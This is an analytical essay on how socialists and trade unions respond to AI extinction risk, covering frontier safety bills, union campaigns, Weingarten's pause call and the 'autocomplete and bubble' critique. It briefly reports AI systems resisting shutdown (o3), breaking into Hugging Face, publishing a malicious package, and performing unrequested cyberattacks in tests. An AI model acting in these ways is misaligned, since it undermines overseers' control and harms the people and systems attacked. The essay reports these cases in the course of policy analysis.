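Workers Power, a British Trotskyist group, accepts far more of the extinction argument. Workers Power's *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies* reviews the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The review finds their case compelling, and it cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. (Results of this kind depend heavily on what the researchers told the model to do.)

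Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, enforced by a treaty that would put all powerful computing hardware in monitored locations. Governments that signed it would be ready to attack data centers in countries that refused to comply. Workers Power calls this plan both utopian and reactionary. It doubts that governments which ignored thousands of papers on climate change will listen to a book about AI, and it expects powerful states to use the treaty against weaker ones, as it thinks they have used the rules on nuclear weapons. It also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's wish to leave jobs and surveillance out of the campaign, because it thinks those harms would bring workers into it.

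Its own program begins with an inquiry by trade unions, the left and AI campaigners, including Yudkowsky's institute. Workers would inspect the books of technology companies and government departments, then take over the companies' laboratories and data centers without compensating the owners. Workers and users would control how these were run.

### Whether public ownership would make AI safer

Public ownership would remove some of the pressure that Lovely describes. A public laboratory has no investors to satisfy, so it could actually give a safety team 20 percent of its computers, and it could wait. But states can also race each other. Workers Power blames the AI race on states and "great power imperialist competition" as well as on profit. Lovely told Robinson that capitalist competition had caused much of the recent recklessness, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, which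 he finds "even scarier" between countries.

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because its rival had them. Trotskyists reply that a bureaucracy ruled the Soviet Union, not its workers. But even a thoroughly democratic workers' state would have the same reason to build advanced AI if a hostile power had it, and its citizens might well vote to do so. Robinson's example is more encouraging because two states with opposed economic systems agreed to limit weapons while both systems survived. A workers' state would also need such agreements, and Workers Power does not explain how that state would deal with a rival that kept building AI.

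Advocates of regulation have a different weakness: they need the consent of politicians whom the industry can pressure. Robinson thought SB 1047 was an obvious measure, but Newsom vetoed it. Lovely thinks strong rules will probably come only after a smaller disaster. Workers Power has good reason to doubt that such governments will act in time. But expropriating the industry would take even more political power, and the review gives no reason to think workers would win it sooner.

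Who owns AI also matters less to whether it can be controlled than the review assumes. The review claims that alignment is impossible while capitalists have a monopoly on AI. Yet the difficulties it takes from Yudkowsky and Soares are technical: nobody understands what training has produced, a superintelligence would find any gap in its restraints, and engineers would get only one attempt. A cooperative would face all of these too. The engineering failures the review mentions include Chernobyl, where the reactor was state-owned and not run for profit.

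Chernobyl offers some support for workers' control, as distinct from state ownership. Soviet officials knew before the accident that the reactor's control rods had a dangerous flaw, but did not tell its operators. Operators with a right to see the files might have refused to run the reactor. Workers who could inspect an AI laboratory's test results could also refuse, provided the tests revealed the danger. Lovely doubts that any technical method can guarantee control over a system more capable than people, so under any owner the safest choice might be not to build one.

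That choice could be hard for socialists as well. Lovely wrote that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier than unplugging such a system. Workers Power expects AI to give "a huge boost to the power of socialist planning", and a government that relied on AI to plan its economy would have the same difficulty switching it off.

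## Labor unions and frontier AI safety laws, 2023 to 2026

Workers Power wants trade unions to open an inquiry into AI companies and then help to take over their laboratories. Most unions have asked for much less, campaigning since 2023 mainly for laws to stop employers from using AI to monitor or fire workers. They have left campaigning about the risk of losing control of AI to others, though a few unions have since begun to campaign on it too. In December 2026 Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), called for an immediate pause on the AI development she considers most dangerous.

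### Why unions began with the workplace

Workplace rules apply to employers. They might restrict electronic monitoring, require a person to review a decision to fire someone, or require notice when a company replaces staff with software. Frontier safety rules apply to the few companies that train the most capable models. Those companies may have to test a model before release, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, submit to outside audits and protect employees who warn of danger. If a hospital lets software schedule its nurses, workplace rules cover the hospital, and frontier safety rules may cover the company that trained the model the software uses.

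American labor law gives unions a strong reason to start with the workplace. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, so a nurses' union can demand a say in scheduling software, but it has no right to bargain with OpenAI over how the company tests its models. Nurses can also see whether their hospital follows a rule about scheduling, while few people outside an AI company can tell whether it has tested a model properly.

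Unions won early protections through bargaining. After long strikes in 2023, Hollywood studios agreed not to require writers to use AI, and to get actors' consent and pay them when making digital replicas of them.

Unions found laws harder to win. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, a priority for the Teamsters. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted automated firing. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state arm of America's main union federation, the AFL-CIO, tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as a narrower version of SB 7.

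Under SB 947, employers could not rely solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. They also could not use it to infer whether someone belongs to a legally protected group (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, 2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, told a hearing that it would ban software that predicts misconduct, because people should not be punished for things they haven't done. Representatives of the federation and the Teamsters testified with him, according to a CalMatters transcript.

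The federation also sponsored SB 951, which would require employers to tell the state when they permanently stop hiring for a job because of AI. A committee proposed adding this to California's existing layoff notice law and covering job cuts that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", according to the California State Assembly. The wording matters because companies rarely cut jobs for a single reason, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can attribute the cuts to the economy.

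Business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills. A labor federation in that position has little influence to spare for laws about AI catastrophes, even if its leaders think the danger is real.

### SB 1047 and the actors' union

California's SB 1047 was the first test of whether unions would support a frontier safety law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told a hearing that it would apply to models that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to check such a model for serious risks in advance and reduce any they found, according to CalMatters. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers to the authorities.

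The bill's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and an economic justice group. None was a union, but in an analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned labor organizations among the bill's supporters. Two large unions backed the bill publicly: the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include janitors and care workers, and SAG-AFTRA, which represents film and television performers.

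SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The union's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, also signed a letter with more than 120 actors and producers. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the signatories complained that "billionaire opponents" of the bill dismissed the concerns behind it as fantastical while leading engineers took them seriously. They added that the bill was about protecting everyone, not artists.

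SB 1047 offered actors no benefit that it did not offer everyone else, so the usual reason for a union to back a law does not explain SAG-AFTRA's support. The union's members had spent 118 days on strike the year before, partly over AI, and may have come to distrust the companies that opposed the bill. But a letter of support takes little effort, so it is better evidence of what the union's leaders believed than of how much they would have given up for the bill.

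The actors' union had more success with its own bills. In September 2024 Newsom signed two laws on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. According to the union, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a replica, and AB 1836 strengthens the rights of performers who have died. Later that month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

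Newsom vetoed many of the workplace bills too, so the unions' losses were not limited to safety laws. The replica laws protected a well-organized group whose strike had made the problem widely known, and they placed little burden on the AI companies.

### The laws that passed, and what they offer workers

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. A California Legislature analysis of the bill quotes the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio on the dilemma that early rules may turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. SB 53 deals with this mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they are doing.

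The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They don't need permission to release a model, but they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

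New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. An opinion article in The Progressive (2026) names SB 53 and RAISE as the two measures that come closest to dealing with an AI catastrophe, but criticizes them for providing routine oversight without a plan for a crisis.

Whistleblower protection is the part of SB 53 that most resembles labor law. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and must not retaliate against them. But the law's special protection covers only employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. A data labeler in Nairobi who noticed something alarming in a model's answers would not qualify, nor would a contractor in San Francisco. Unions are good at finding such gaps and have long experience defending members who report unsafe machinery.

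It is much less clear which unions supported SB 53 or RAISE than which supported SB 1047, and the same is true of three other state bills. California's SB 813, by Senator McNerney, who also wrote the automated-firing bills, would in its original form have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 is a frontier safety bill. Unions may have taken positions on these bills without making headlines, since many positions appear only in the lists of supporters attached to legislative analyses. The table leaves the union position open where it is unclear.

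| Bill | Kind of rule | Main duty | Union position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Workplace | Consent for digital replicas of performers | SAG-AFTRA in favor | Signed September 2024 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier safety | Risk checks and precautions for the largest models | SAG-AFTRA and SEIU in favor | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 7 (2025) | Workplace | Limits on automated firing | California Federation of Labor Unions in favor | Vetoed October 2025 |
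| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier safety | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Unclear | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier safety | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Unclear | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Workplace | Human review before discipline or firing | California Federation of Labor Unions (sponsor), California Nurses Association and Teamsters in favor | Passed the Senate 29–9, then went to Assembly committees |
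| California SB 951 (2026) | Workplace | Notice of job cuts due to AI | California Federation of Labor Unions (sponsor) | Reached Assembly committees |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Federal framework | Would override state AI laws | AFL-CIO, AFT and flight attendants' union against | Released June 2026 |

### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws with a federal one, has put unions and AI safety groups on the same side because it threatens both workplace rules and frontier safety rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The AFL-CIO had opposed the ban.

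President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that allowed the federal government to sue states over their AI laws and withhold grants from them. In an AFT statement, Weingarten objected to the loss of state rules, calling the order "outrageous and likely illegal." She added that AI should be used as a tool.

The unions set out their own proposal in a letter to Congress from the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups, which Elletson (2026) reported in April 2026. The signatories, including the AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME, wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted from the copy published by the Economic Policy Institute), so that states could go further. They argued that a rigid federal framework would quickly become obsolete as the risks changed.

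In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which included preemption. Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, replied "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the bill a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies.

The companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since a model released in one state is available in the others the same day and a catastrophe would not stop at state lines. The unions' proposed federal minimum, which states could exceed, would address the fear of weak federal rules, but companies might still have to follow many different sets of state rules. That objection is less persuasive because Congress has not passed strong rules for the states to duplicate.

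Unions fought federal preemption mainly to protect workers, civil rights and children, and few of their statements mention rogue AI. But preemption could also override SB 53 and RAISE, so by helping to block it, unions may have done more for frontier safety than they did by endorsing SB 1047.

### The AFL-CIO's program and its survey

The AFL-CIO, which has 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers, published a set of AI principles in October 2025. A Democratic senator and a Republican congressman later urged the White House to adopt them. According to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*, the principles outlined in their letter include collective bargaining over AI, openness about what data employers collect, advance notice, retraining, and human judgment at the center of decisions. These principles concern how employers use AI and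 would not restrict what an AI company may build.

Liz Shuler, the federation's president, presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers at the National Press Club in April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) gives the results:

- About half said their employer already used AI.
- 95 percent wanted a person, not a machine, to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay.
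- 94 percent thought employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them.
- 92 percent wanted transparency about AI.
- 7 percent said their employer had told them about such monitoring.

If the sample was random, the margin of error is about three percentage points, too small to affect these findings. The questions are a bigger problem, because hardly anyone wants a computer to fire them and a federation that asks about it will get near-unanimous support. Shuler called the difference between 94 and 7 percent a ten-to-one gap (it is more than thirteen to one), but many of those workers may have heard nothing from their employer because it does not monitor them with AI. The survey is good evidence that the federation's program is popular among workers, but it gives little evidence of how much they would give up for it. The results Shuler presented include nothing about catastrophic risk.

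She did argue that AI at work can already kill. She described a worker who reported feeling ill, got an order from an AI system to keep working or lose the job, and died. The danger in that story comes from an employer letting software give orders, and a rule requiring a human supervisor to make those decisions would address it directly.

At an event with Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Shuler also called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", Futurism reports. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, joined them and demanded a fair share of the profits for the working class. In September Shuler spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where people from the left and the right met to oppose the AI companies. Her complaint resembles the third step of the extinction argument, in which competition pushes firms to release systems too soon. But she uses it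 to demand protections at work, while safety researchers want limits on the systems themselves.

After its 2026 convention, the federation would push for state laws through its local councils and make AI a central issue in the midterm and presidential elections, Shuler told Eleanor Mueller of Semafor. Mueller asked about proposals for AI companies to give the government shares so that the public would receive some of the returns. Shuler was skeptical, saying this had not "necessarily been our vision", but added that the federation had taken no position when Trump tried the idea in other industries.

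This is far from the socialist demand for public ownership. Part of the reason is surely that she does not expect Trump's plans to benefit workers. But she also considered the federation's own plan more responsible, and agreed when Mueller suggested that she cared less about the returns than about how companies create them. People worried about safety have a reason to share her doubts, because a government that owned a tenth of OpenAI would profit whenever OpenAI did and might become less willing to restrain it.

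### Electricians, nurses and the data centers

Shuler also confirmed to Mueller that she would not support a data-center moratorium. Sanders had introduced a bill to impose one in March 2026, so this was the clearest disagreement between the federation and its best-known ally in the Senate.

The construction unions are the main reason for that answer. While other unions seek protection from AI, the building trades are already benefiting from the data-center boom (Hsu and Martin (2026), *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). Delegates at the AFL-CIO's convention argued about this and agreed on a compromise that data centers should have the support of nearby communities, pay their fair share, take care with water and electricity, and provide good union jobs. "We can have both," Shuler said. She also warned that companies might build abroad instead.

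Other unions in the federation want data center construction to stop. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors back Sanders's bill. Few of their members build data centers, so a moratorium would take much less work from them than from electricians.

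National Nurses United has gone further, joining a national walkout campaign to "Freeze AI" as a partner. The campaign group Irreplaceable called the walkout for October 20, 2026, and its website, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners, of which the nurses' union was the only labor union. The site opens with warnings from people in the industry, including an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. It then covers stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance.

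A union can join such a coalition for any one of these reasons. Nurses in California protested against AI in hospitals in 2024 because they thought it endangered patients, and that alone could explain their support for a freeze. But the campaign their union endorsed leads with the risk of extinction, and a union that found that idea ridiculous would probably not have joined.

The dispute also matters for frontier safety because companies need data centers to train larger models. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could still train models in their existing data centers. Shuler's point about building abroad applies to safety as well as to jobs.

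### Britain and Europe

British unions first responded to the extinction argument in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, before his government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the country's main union federation, helped to organize the letter, and more than 100 organizations and individuals signed it, including the AFL-CIO. The signatories objected that the summit had shut out the workers most affected by AI and focused on distant dangers. In April 2024, the TUC published a draft AI employment bill that would require employers to assess the risks of AI systems, consult staff and give people a right to human review.

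Unions in the European Union have more laws they can use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software used to hire or manage workers as high-risk, and sets safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A separate directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. German works councils, which employees elect, can block software that monitors staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them. The European Trade Union Confederation still considers the AI Act too weak on workplace issues and wants a directive on management by algorithm.

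Shuler told Mueller that she thought the United States was at the forefront of the effort to protect workers from AI. That overstates the US position on binding rules, because European unions can often insist on protections that American unions are still asking governors to sign into law.

In 2025 about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because they objected to military uses of the company's technology. This is a rare case of union organizing inside a frontier AI laboratory. A union there could bargain for terms that no outside union can, such as a right to refuse work on a system that staff consider unsafe.

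### Weingarten's change of position

Among leaders of large American unions, Randi Weingarten, president of the 1.8-million-member American Federation of Teachers (AFT), has come closest to arguing that AI could cause human extinction. In an AFT statement after a 2023 Senate forum on AI, she spoke of "serious concerns for democracy and humankind", but asked for commonsense safeguards and stressed the technology's promise.

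In July 2025 the AFT opened a National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Education International, Weingarten reasoned that if teachers and their unions stayed out, people with other priorities would shape the technology for them. Less than a year later, she called for limits on student use of AI and described classroom technology as "a huge experiment on kids" (Sparks 2026).

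The American Federation of Teachers adopted a long resolution on AI, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, at its convention on July 18, 2026. The resolution demands bargaining rights over AI, a right to refuse unsafe systems, a tax on technology companies and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. It also opposes the unrestricted use of AI in war. It does not mention extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI.

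Two months later, Weingarten wrote in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) that warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate and even extinguish humanity are "no longer the ..." (quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*). She urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and in early September several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Weingarten has since cited warnings from people inside the companies as a reason for alarm.

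On December 1, Weingarten (2026) followed her earlier warning with *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, which calls for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist. She writes that "voluntary corporate assurances are not enough." She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without meaningful human oversight.

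Weingarten's pause goes well beyond SB 53, which lets a company release any model if it follows its published plan and reports what goes wrong. The pause is also less definite than Wiener's 2024 bill, which set thresholds for computing operations and training cost. To enact the pause, legislators would have to decide which systems pose a catastrophic risk, and if the companies made that judgment themselves, the pause might cover nothing.

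### The AI companies' money

Weingarten's critics point to the academy's funders. Microsoft provides $12.5 million of the academy's five-year, $23 million budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The academy aims to train 400,000 educators. Two local union leaders in New York had already complained, in MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), that the AFT launched it with little input from ordinary members, though they also saw potential in it.

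In its article, the World Socialist Web Site mainly criticizes a safety standard for schools that Weingarten and Microsoft announced on September 9, 2026. The standard stops Microsoft from training AI models on student and teacher data. The site objects that the agreement excludes general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, applies to a school district only on request, and expires after two years. Weingarten describes the standard's commitments as binding and independently certified. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but teachers can check its objections against the terms of the agreement.

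Weingarten has demanded a pause that would hurt all three donors, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies bought her silence. But her demand was less defiant than it looks, because Anthropic's chief executive had already said in September that AI companies must slow down. The risk of influence is greater in the classroom, where the donors sell products and the academy teaches people to use them. If the AFT depended on Microsoft for teacher training, it would find it awkward to tell teachers to stop using Copilot, whatever its president thought about superintelligence.

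### How far the movement has gone

Union leaders' statements on frontier AI risk have changed faster than their organizations' commitments. In 2023 the AFL-CIO signed a letter that treated frontier risk as a distraction from workers' problems. By late 2026 the president of one of its largest unions wanted a pause because of that risk, and another of its unions had joined a campaign for a freeze. Yet the AI bills that California's labor federation sponsored in 2026 were about firing and layoffs. Sponsoring a bill is better evidence of a union's priorities than signing a letter, because a sponsor has to find witnesses, negotiate amendments and use up favors.

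Weingarten's call for a pause also lacks the mandate of a convention vote. She wrote "I am calling for" a pause, and the resolution delegates had adopted in July does not include that demand. Union presidents often take public positions before their members do, and Weingarten's members may well agree with her. Until they vote on it, a legislator can treat the pause as one influential person's opinion.

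The gap between workplace rules and frontier safety rules may be easier to close than it appears. Unions already want people to make the important decisions, employers to report what their machines do, and workers to be free to warn of danger. An AI company that had to meet those demands for its own staff would be safer. Unions could make these demands without first deciding how likely AI is to cause extinction, and they could start by pushing to extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors.

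A pause is harder for unions to support, because some of their members would lose work. Electricians and pipefitters have more direct power over frontier AI than any other organized workers, since the companies can't expand without the data centers these workers build. They also have the most to lose if construction stops. To win their support for a halt, the union movement would have to offer them something in return, such as guaranteed work on power lines, schools or housing, and the AFL-CIO's compromise on data centers includes no such offer.

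## The claim that AI is only autocomplete and a bubble, 2025 to 2026

A pause on AI development makes sense only if AI systems can do something dangerous, or soon will be able to. Many left-wing writers doubt this. They argue that chatbots guess words without understanding anything, that AI systems can't do the work their sellers promise, and that the investment in them is a bubble that will collapse. They therefore expect talk of extinction to fade with the rest of the hype.

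### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. After "The nurse put a bandage on the patient's", it might give "arm" a probability of 35 percent, "leg" 25 percent, "head" 15 percent and "piano" almost zero. A chatbot writes a whole essay by picking one of the likelier words, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation for the next word.

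A language model learns its probabilities in training. It has to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and whenever it gives the real word a low probability, the training procedure slightly adjusts its internal numbers. Many words are easy to predict because they belong to common phrases, but others are harder. A model that has to complete "4,817 + 2,955 =" has probably never seen that sum, so it will predict better if training has given it some way of adding. "Next-word prediction" is an accurate name for the task, but it doesn't explain how the model does it.

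In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that strings bits of language together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". (Stochastic means governed by chance.) They argued that the text has no intention or model of the world behind it, and that readers supply the meaning out of habit. They worried that more fluent systems would make harmful errors harder to notice, such as the one that led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

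The philosophical argument comes from an earlier paper, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which distinguishes the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, and argues that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

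A current chatbot can give sensible advice about the sticks, so the example no longer accurately shows what such systems do. The argument about meaning may still be right. Dan Kagan-Kans, whose article in Transformer criticized the left's use of this argument, points out that Bender thinks form cannot lead to meaning "in principle", so no improvement in the systems could change her conclusion.

Researchers can test whether a model contains any representation of what its text is about. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could still read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction can't produce a representation of anything, though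 an Othello board is far simpler than the world.

Since 2021, developers have also started rewarding models for answers that people prefer and for programs that run correctly, so the models no longer learn only from text. Bender could reply that a reward is just one more signal without meaning. Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on the definition of understanding, which philosophers have not agreed on.

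### From a conference paper to the magazines

In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the argument to general readers in *The AI Con*. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna think people's social skills make them easy to fool, because people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text. Kirkus Reviews notes that they accept that AI has some modest uses, such as spell-checking and medical image processing.

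*Large Language Muddle*, an editorial from the literary magazine n+1 available on Truthdig, reached a more militant conclusion that year. It urged writers and teachers to refuse AI and make its use shameful. It also predicted that the bubble would burst and that progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." But it warned that machine writing would become harder to detect until the systems stopped improving.

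Cory Doctorow gave the fullest version of the claim in a lecture at the University of Washington that December. The lecture summarized *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a book he had written over the summer, which came out in June 2026. In the book, he borrows the term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine, like an Amazon driver whose van watches his eyes and reports him if he misses his quota.

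His main example is a hospital that could buy software to give its radiologists a second opinion, which would catch more tumors and cost more money. But he expects the seller to propose that the hospital fire nine-tenths of its radiologists and save $20 million a year, of which the seller would take half. The remaining radiologists would have to check the software's work at its speed and take the blame for its mistakes. People are bad at this because they lose concentration when errors are rare. Airport screeners, he says, are excellent at spotting water bottles but often miss the guns that government testers try to smuggle past them.

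### Three separate claims

Someone could accept any one of the three claims about AI, that it lacks understanding, that it does work poorly, or that it is a financial bubble, and reject the other two. A pocket calculator understands nothing and does arithmetic better than an accountant, while a new employee may understand a job perfectly and still be too careless to do it. Britain's railways carried passengers for generations after the investment mania of the 1840s had ruined many of their investors.

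Some skeptics connect the claim that AI is only autocomplete to the claim that it is a bubble. In *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, Marcus argues that systems without a model of the world can't be reliable, and that without reliability, profits will be limited. The argument is reasonable, but each step needs its own evidence. For example, a system without a world model might become reliable enough if other software checks its answers, and an unreliable system might still make money.

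Only the claim about what AI can do bears directly on the risk of extinction. A system that understands nothing could still break into a power grid, and a model would work just as well after the company that made it went bankrupt.

### What the systems could do by 2026

The n+1 editors made their forecast of a stall just after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it is easy to check. The research organization METR estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. For a Claude model that METR tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

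AI improved even faster at mathematics. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected and slightly smaller set. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and its correctness does not depend on whether Claude understood it.

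Doctorow used an example from computer security to show how word-guessing goes wrong. Programmers use shared packages of code, and an AI system sometimes tries to use a package that doesn't exist because the name sounds likely. Criminals can publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the AI to install it. This is a real danger, but by 2026 AI systems could also publish harmful packages themselves. That July, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had published a malicious package during a badly configured test, and that the package had run on 15 systems.

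All of this shows that the systems can do difficult work, though it may still be true that they can't be trusted to do a job.

### The evidence on the skeptics' side

METR's figures describe tasks that an agent completes half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a worker. The best results also come from fields where a machine can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a computer break-in succeeded. A machine can't check a legal brief or a letter to a patient in the same way. The LPE Project cites two scientists who call language models "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the models produce statements without regard to whether they are true. On this view, models designed this way will always make errors.

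OpenAI's own figures lend some support. In September 2026 the company reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

AI has affected business less than its test scores suggest. The LPE Project relies on a 2025 METR study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent, although they believed it had sped them up. That study tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about current ones. Better evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey reported in August that 40 percent of large companies were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year before, but the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed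 at 37 percent.

Companies have also been slow to adopt AI. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they used it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Individuals have adopted it much faster. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*.

This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weaker evidence about what AI can do, because firms can take years to reorganize around a new technology. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, even though the motors worked well from the start.

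It is also not evidence of safety. Unlike an employee, who has to succeed nearly every time, an attacker can keep trying. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out a complete attack that nobody had requested. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in five runs would be 82 percent.

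### Growth stocks, debt and the bubble

Doctorow attributes the investment in AI to how stock markets value growth. By his figures, investors pay $36 for each dollar Amazon earns and $10 for each dollar the retailer Target earns, because they expect Amazon to keep growing. If they decided Amazon had stopped growing and valued it like Target, it would lose about 72 percent of its value even if its earnings stayed the same. Executives of companies that already dominate their markets therefore always need a new story about growth. Doctorow thinks cryptocurrency and the metaverse served this purpose before AI did.

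That plausibly explains why executives would exaggerate, but it can't show that AI won't be profitable. Revenue has grown too fast for the whole business to be only hype. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

But spending is much larger. The LPE Project expected big technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and the companies themselves later planned to spend about $725 billion. The two developers' combined sales are roughly a seventh of that. The comparison is crude, because data centers last several years and also serve other customers, but sales would have to keep growing very fast to justify the cost.

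Timing makes a crash more likely. Many data centers depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so the LPE Project argues that markets could crash even if AI eventually transforms the economy, simply because the revenue arrives too late. The damage would be wide. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) estimates that companies closely linked to generative AI drove 80 percent of the American stock market's growth across much of 2025, and that data-center investment accounted for about half of economic growth. (It adds that this investment is a larger part of the economy than all consumer spending, which can be true only of growth, since consumer spending is about two-thirds of the economy.)

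Skeptics have done worse at predicting when the crash will come. Marcus thought the AI boom would probably collapse in 2026, yet that autumn OpenAI was reportedly discussing a share sale that would value it at more than $1.2 trillion. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, compared AI to Uber, which he said lost money on every ride and would collapse when it ran out of gullible investors. Two months later, Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a public company. Neither mistake proves that AI is a sound investment, because bubbles often last longer than skeptics predict.

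Doctorow expects most large models to disappear after the crash because the data centers would cost too much to run, and he hopes that cheap chips and small free models will survive. But his own example of a useful bubble suggests a different outcome. After the telecom company WorldCom collapsed in a fraud, AT&T used some of its abandoned fiber-optic cable to connect Doctorow's home. Someone who bought a bankrupt data center at a tenth of its price could likewise run large models much more cheaply than the first owner. A crash would probably delay the next generation of AI, but the current models would remain in use.

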